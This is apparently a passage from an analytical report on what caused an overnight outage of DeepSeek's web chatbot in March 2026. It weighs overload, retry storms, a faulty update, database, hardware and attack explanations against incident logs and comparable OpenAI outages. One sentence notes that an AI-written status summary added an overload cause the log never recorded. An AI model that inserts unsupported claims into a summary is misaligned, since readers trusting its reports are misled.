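DeepSeek listed only the web chat service as affected in both incidents, which is the most useful clue to the cause. It suggests that the fault was in the first two steps of the route, or in model servers that the API didn't use. But staff may not always have marked every affected component. Pingoru's copy of the March 31 incident, for example, has the API in the title but not among the affected components. The API could therefore have been slow overnight without anyone recording it, but its April uptime figure rules out a recorded outage of several hours.

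The first incident reached the "identified" stage, so staff thought they knew the cause, but the chatbot was failing again 72 minutes after their fix. Staff may have treated a symptom, such as a full queue, rather than the cause. Or they may have repaired the fault, and something else then broke, possibly because of the repair.

Staff never reported identifying the cause of the second incident, but this is weak evidence that they hadn't found it, since DeepSeek often skipped that stage. The timing is more informative, because the first overnight fix lasted at most 52 minutes and the next came almost seven hours later.

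Two fixes in a row held for about an hour each. If a crowd of returning users had been the problem, the chatbot should have failed again within minutes. An hour's delay suggests that some resource was slowly running out, such as memory that a faulty program never releases or a limited number of database connections. Restarting the servers would free that resource, and the chatbot would work until it ran out again. This is only a guess from two intervals. The second fix also failed sooner than the first, although fewer people in China were awake to use the chatbot, which counts against this explanation.

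### Was it overload?

Overload is the most popular explanation. The service was free, demand was rising across the industry, and DeepSeek later admitted it was short of high-end chips. The first failure also came on a Sunday evening, when many people would have been using the app. Overload could still be the cause even though the API kept working, if DeepSeek reserved capacity for paying customers. A shortage would then affect the free chatbot first.

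One user blamed people who kept clicking "Retry". Engineers call this effect a retry storm. To see how it grows, suppose 120 new requests arrive each second and the servers can answer 100. After a failed attempt, the user or the app tries again, up to four attempts in all. Suppose also that failed attempts use no server capacity.

The servers still answer 100 requests a second, so 20 of every 120 fail all four times. If each attempt has the same chance *f* of failing, then:

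f⁴ = 20 / 120, so f ≈ 0.639

Only about 36% of attempts succeed. Since the successes have to add up to 100 a second, the total number of attempts is:

100 / (1 − 0.639) ≈ 277 per second

Retries have turned demand that was 20% above capacity into traffic at almost three times capacity, but the same number of people get answers as before. Of the 120 requests, 100 would have succeeded at the first attempt without retries, and 100 still succeed with them, after a longer wait. This kind of storm makes the service irritating to use, but five out of six requests still get through.

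An overload also clears by itself. When demand falls to 80 requests a second, the servers can answer every new request while working through the backlog. Retries stop because requests no longer fail. In China this should have happened by the early hours of Monday.

### Overloads that don't clear

The example changes completely if failed attempts use up capacity. A server may spend several seconds on an answer before the user's app gives up waiting, and that work is wasted. Suppose each failed attempt costs half as much work as a successful one, and demand has fallen to 80 requests a second. If every attempt is failing, each request is tried four times:

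80 × 4 × 0.5 = 160 units of work per second

The servers can do only 100 units, so they spend all their time on attempts that will fail. They could easily handle 80 requests a second if the overload cleared, but it never does. Engineers call this a metastable failure, an overload that continues after its original cause is gone.

| Requests per second | Service that is working | Service that is already failing |
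|---|---|---|
| 120 | Becomes overloaded | Stays down |
| 80 | Keeps working | Stays down (160 units of work) |
| 45 | Keeps working | Recovers (90 units of work) |

With these numbers, the service recovers by itself only when demand falls below 50 requests a second, half of what it can normally handle. DeepSeek's demand may not have fallen that far overnight in Beijing, because it was daytime in America.

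OpenAI describes several serious incidents of this type, in which the database behind ChatGPT became overloaded. Each began when a cache stopped working, a demanding kind of query became too common, or a new feature's launch caused a surge of writes. The database slowed down, requests timed out, and retries added to the load until all of ChatGPT and the API were at risk. One of OpenAI's defenses, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Scaled to 800 Million Users With Postgres*, is a lock on missing items in the cache. When many requests need the same missing item, only one fetches it from the database, and the rest wait.

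A metastable failure could explain why the chatbot was still down at 4 a.m., but it explains less well why the outage lasted until 9:13. The standard fix is to turn away almost all users at the gateway, let the servers recover, and readmit users in small groups. A team that recognizes the problem can do this in well under an hour. DeepSeek's staff knew how to restrict access, since they had limited registrations in January 2025.

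They should also have had chips to spare. In the 2025 overview, DeepSeek explained that it used all its servers for answering users in the daytime and moved some to research and training at night. If it ran all 278 servers for 16 hours a day, the average of about 227 implies that it needed only this many for the other eight:

(226.75 × 24 − 278 × 16) / 8 ≈ 124 servers

More than half of the servers would have been free for research, and DeepSeek could have called them back in an emergency. The system may have changed by March 2026, and training V4 may have tied up some of the servers. An automatic transfer that took away too many servers could have caused the failure after midnight, but staff would only have had to reverse the transfer to fix it.

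Overload could have started the trouble on Sunday evening, and retries probably made the night's repairs harder. But overload alone doesn't convincingly explain the overnight failure, because the service failed when demand was lowest and came back when demand was rising. There is also little direct evidence for overload. In IsDown's summary, an AI added the "server overload problem" to what the log recorded. Yicai reports that industry analysts suspected a shortage of computing power, but they were talking about the October outage, which began on a weekday morning.

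### Was it an update?

Companies often break their own services. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) describes the best-documented case at an AI company. After OpenAI installed a new program to monitor its own systems, all of its services failed or slowed badly for 4 hours and 22 minutes on December 11, 2024.

OpenAI runs its services on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across large clusters of servers. Each cluster has a control plane, which keeps track of what runs where. The new program made every server send the control plane demanding requests, which took more computing resources to handle in larger clusters. *13th December 2024* (Willison, 2024) quotes OpenAI's explanation that thousands of servers did this at the same time. The control planes of most large clusters collapsed.

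Services kept working for about 20 minutes because they had saved the network addresses of the other services they needed. When the saved addresses expired, services could no longer find each other. By then OpenAI had installed the program almost everywhere.

OpenAI's engineers soon knew what was wrong, but they needed the control plane to remove the program, and it was overloaded. According to DZone's *What We Should Learn From OpenAI's Downtime Incident*, they eventually got in by simultaneously shrinking the clusters, blocking access to the control plane's interface, and giving it more servers.

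The case shows that a faulty update can sometimes prevent staff from undoing it. This answers the main objection to an update as the cause of DeepSeek's outage, which is that staff can normally undo one in minutes. An update can also be hard to undo because it changes the data itself. If a new version of the chat service had rewritten millions of stored conversations in a new format, the old version might not have been able to read them after staff reinstalled it.

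A change can also expose an older fault. In a September 2025 postmortem, Anthropic described a bug that sent some requests to servers set up for a million-token context window. The bug affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, but 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to load balancing. It caused poor answers, not an outage, but it may be relevant to DeepSeek, which had introduced its own million-token window in February 2026 and had probably added new server settings for it.

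DeepSeek had reasons to be changing its chatbot in late March. It launched the new modes on April 8, nine days after the outage, and V4 on April 24. New modes need changes to the app, the scheduler and the way the service stores conversations, and it would have made sense to install and test those changes before users could see them.

Incidents were also unusually common that spring. Ten of the 16 in Pingoru's list for January 1 to May 8 fell in the 54 days from February 28 to April 22, more than twice the rate of the other 74 days. Rebuilding the service would produce such a pattern, but so would growing traffic, and with only 16 incidents some of the difference could be chance.

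The hour of the first failure fits less well. Engineers prefer to make risky changes when few people are using a service, and 9:35 p.m. on a Sunday would be an odd time for one. The second failure, at 12:20 a.m., came at a more usual time for maintenance. Staff might have applied a temporary fix on Sunday evening, then caused the second failure by trying a proper fix after midnight. The log contains no evidence for or against this.

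The outage's timing is weaker evidence of a link to V4 than it seems. People had expected the model since January, so an outage in almost any week of the spring would have come shortly before its supposed release. An update of some kind is a good explanation for the outage, but the idea that it was for V4 is a reasonable guess.

### Was it the conversation database or the login service?

The conversation database is a plausible cause because the chatbot can't work without it and the API doesn't need it. It is also hard to duplicate because every server has to use the same record of a user's conversation, whereas any number of identical model servers can answer a question.

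Stanford CS145's *How Postgres Handles OpenAI's 800 Million Users* explains that OpenAI used one main database server for all of ChatGPT's writing and dozens of copies for reading. The other copies take over if one fails. If the main server fails, users may still be able to read their old chats, but they can't save new messages until another server takes its place. How DeepSeek organizes its database is not public.

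If DeepSeek's database were set up like OpenAI's, the failure of its main server would produce several of the symptoms of March 29–30. New chats would not start, but the API would keep working. Requests to the chat service would pile up waiting for the database until the service began refusing new ones.

A database repair could also explain why DeepSeek posted nothing between 2:16 and 9:13 a.m., and why the fix that followed lasted. Repairing a large database may take hours even when staff know what to do, because they may have to copy it from a backup and check that nothing is missing. At 5 gigabytes a second, a 100-terabyte database takes about five and a half hours to copy. (DeepSeek has not published the size of its own.) Staff would have little to announce during the repair, and the service would stay up once it was complete.

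OpenAI had a similar split between services on December 26, 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), errors began at 10:40 a.m. Pacific time after trouble at a cloud provider's data center. The API began to recover at about 3:05 p.m., but ChatGPT did not recover fully until 8:16 p.m., more than nine and a half hours after the errors began. These times mark different stages of recovery, but ChatGPT was clearly affected more. OpenAI promised that its planned changes would make switching to a backup system much faster.

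A login fault would also leave the API working. DeepSeek's staff mentioned logins and chat histories in the log in May 2025 but not in March 2026, but this omission is weak evidence because they had stopped writing such notes by then. The reported symptoms fit a login fault less well than a database fault, since people who can't log in usually see a login page or an error about their account, and none of the reports describes either.

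The October apology adds a little support. In it, DeepSeek said its overhaul of the service included finding and removing "single-point dependencies". A database server that handles all writes is a clear example. If DeepSeek still had such weak points in October, it presumably had them in March too. But the October outage also took down the API, so the part that failed then was probably shared by the chatbot and the API.

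This explanation is weakest for the first evening. Staff had the chatbot working again at 11:08 p.m., an hour and a half after they began to investigate, which is too short for a long database repair. They might have switched to a backup server that later failed as well, or restarted a database that was already damaged. Both happen, but the explanation needs an extra assumption in either case.

### Was it hardware, the network or an attack?

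Servers, cables and power supplies fail all the time in a large data center, and well-run services stay up when they do. A hardware failure would have had to hit a part with no working backup to take the chatbot down overnight, such as the network equipment in front of the chat service or the storage behind its database. Replacing such a part could easily take seven hours at night. Faulty network equipment can also work for an hour and then fail again, which matches the two short-lived fixes.

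A failure among the model servers is less likely, because it would probably have disrupted DeepSeek's API as well as the chatbot, unless the two ran on separate machines. When an operating system update cut many of OpenAI's model servers off from the network on June 10, 2025, both ChatGPT and the API suffered, and full recovery took most of the day. An incident on April 20 affected only the Instant Mode of DeepSeek's chatbot, which is slight evidence that parts of the chatbot had their own machines or software. But that incident came after the new modes had arrived, so it may not reflect the setup in March.

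One reason to suspect an attack is that DeepSeek blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" for its troubles in January 2025. *Chinese state media blames US for cyberattack that disrupted DeepSeek* (Sankaran, 2025) reports that those attackers also tried to crack users' credentials, which would put load on the login service. A flood of fake traffic aimed at the public website could take down the chatbot without affecting the API. An attacker can also stop and start again, which would explain why the chatbot kept failing after fixes that seemed to work.

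There is no positive evidence that an attack caused the March outage. In January 2025, DeepSeek mentioned attacks within hours and restricted registrations. It did neither in March, although an attack would have been a less embarrassing explanation than most. DeepSeek usually gives no reasons for its outages, however, so its silence is weaker evidence against an attack than another company's would be. None of the press reports of the outage mentions an attack, and neither do the developers' guesses that Caixin collected.

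### Which explanation fits best?

The explanations differ most in how they account for three facts: the API kept working, the chatbot stayed down through the night in China, and the early fixes didn't last.

| Explanation | API kept working | Down until morning | Early fixes failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few chips for the demand | Only with reserved capacity | Poor fit | Fits the evening, not the night |
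| Self-sustaining overload | Fits if the database was overloaded | Possible, if staff missed it | Fits |
| Faulty update | Fits if it changed only the chatbot | Fits if staff could not undo it | Fits |
| Conversation database | Fits | Fits well | Needs an extra assumption |
| Hardware or network | Fits for some parts | Fits | Fits |
| Attack | Fits | Possible | Fits |

The best single explanation is a fault in the conversation database or the software around it. An update most likely triggered the fault, with a hardware failure the next most likely trigger. Retries would then have added to the load each time the chatbot came back. An attack would fit the three facts about as well as a hardware failure, but it is less likely because DeepSeek had announced an earlier attack and would probably have announced this one too. The chip shortage is the least likely cause of the overnight failure,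 though it may have left DeepSeek with less spare capacity to cope with a fault.

This ranking depends heavily on the component list in the log. If the API was also having problems that night and staff forgot to mark it, a fault in the shared model servers or their store of earlier results becomes much more plausible.

DeepSeek could determine the cause from records that any company of its size would keep. The list of software changes for March 29 and 30 would show whether anyone had installed something shortly before 9:35 p.m. or 12:20 a.m., and whether staff removed it before the last fix. Traffic counts at the gateway would distinguish ordinary heavy use from a retry storm, in which the same accounts repeatedly send the same messages, or an attack, in which traffic comes from addresses that have never used the chatbot. The most decisive record would be the load on the model servers at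 around 4 a.m. If they were nearly idle while users were getting errors, the fault was in the systems that handle requests before they reach those servers, and more chips would not have helped.

Outsiders have less evidence to examine. Screenshots from that night could show old conversations opening while new ones failed, and that would point to a database that could be read but not written to. Developers who log their API calls could check whether response times rose after 12:20 a.m. Beijing time. If the API slowed down and recovered at the same times as the chatbot failed and recovered, that would suggest the two services shared the part that broke.
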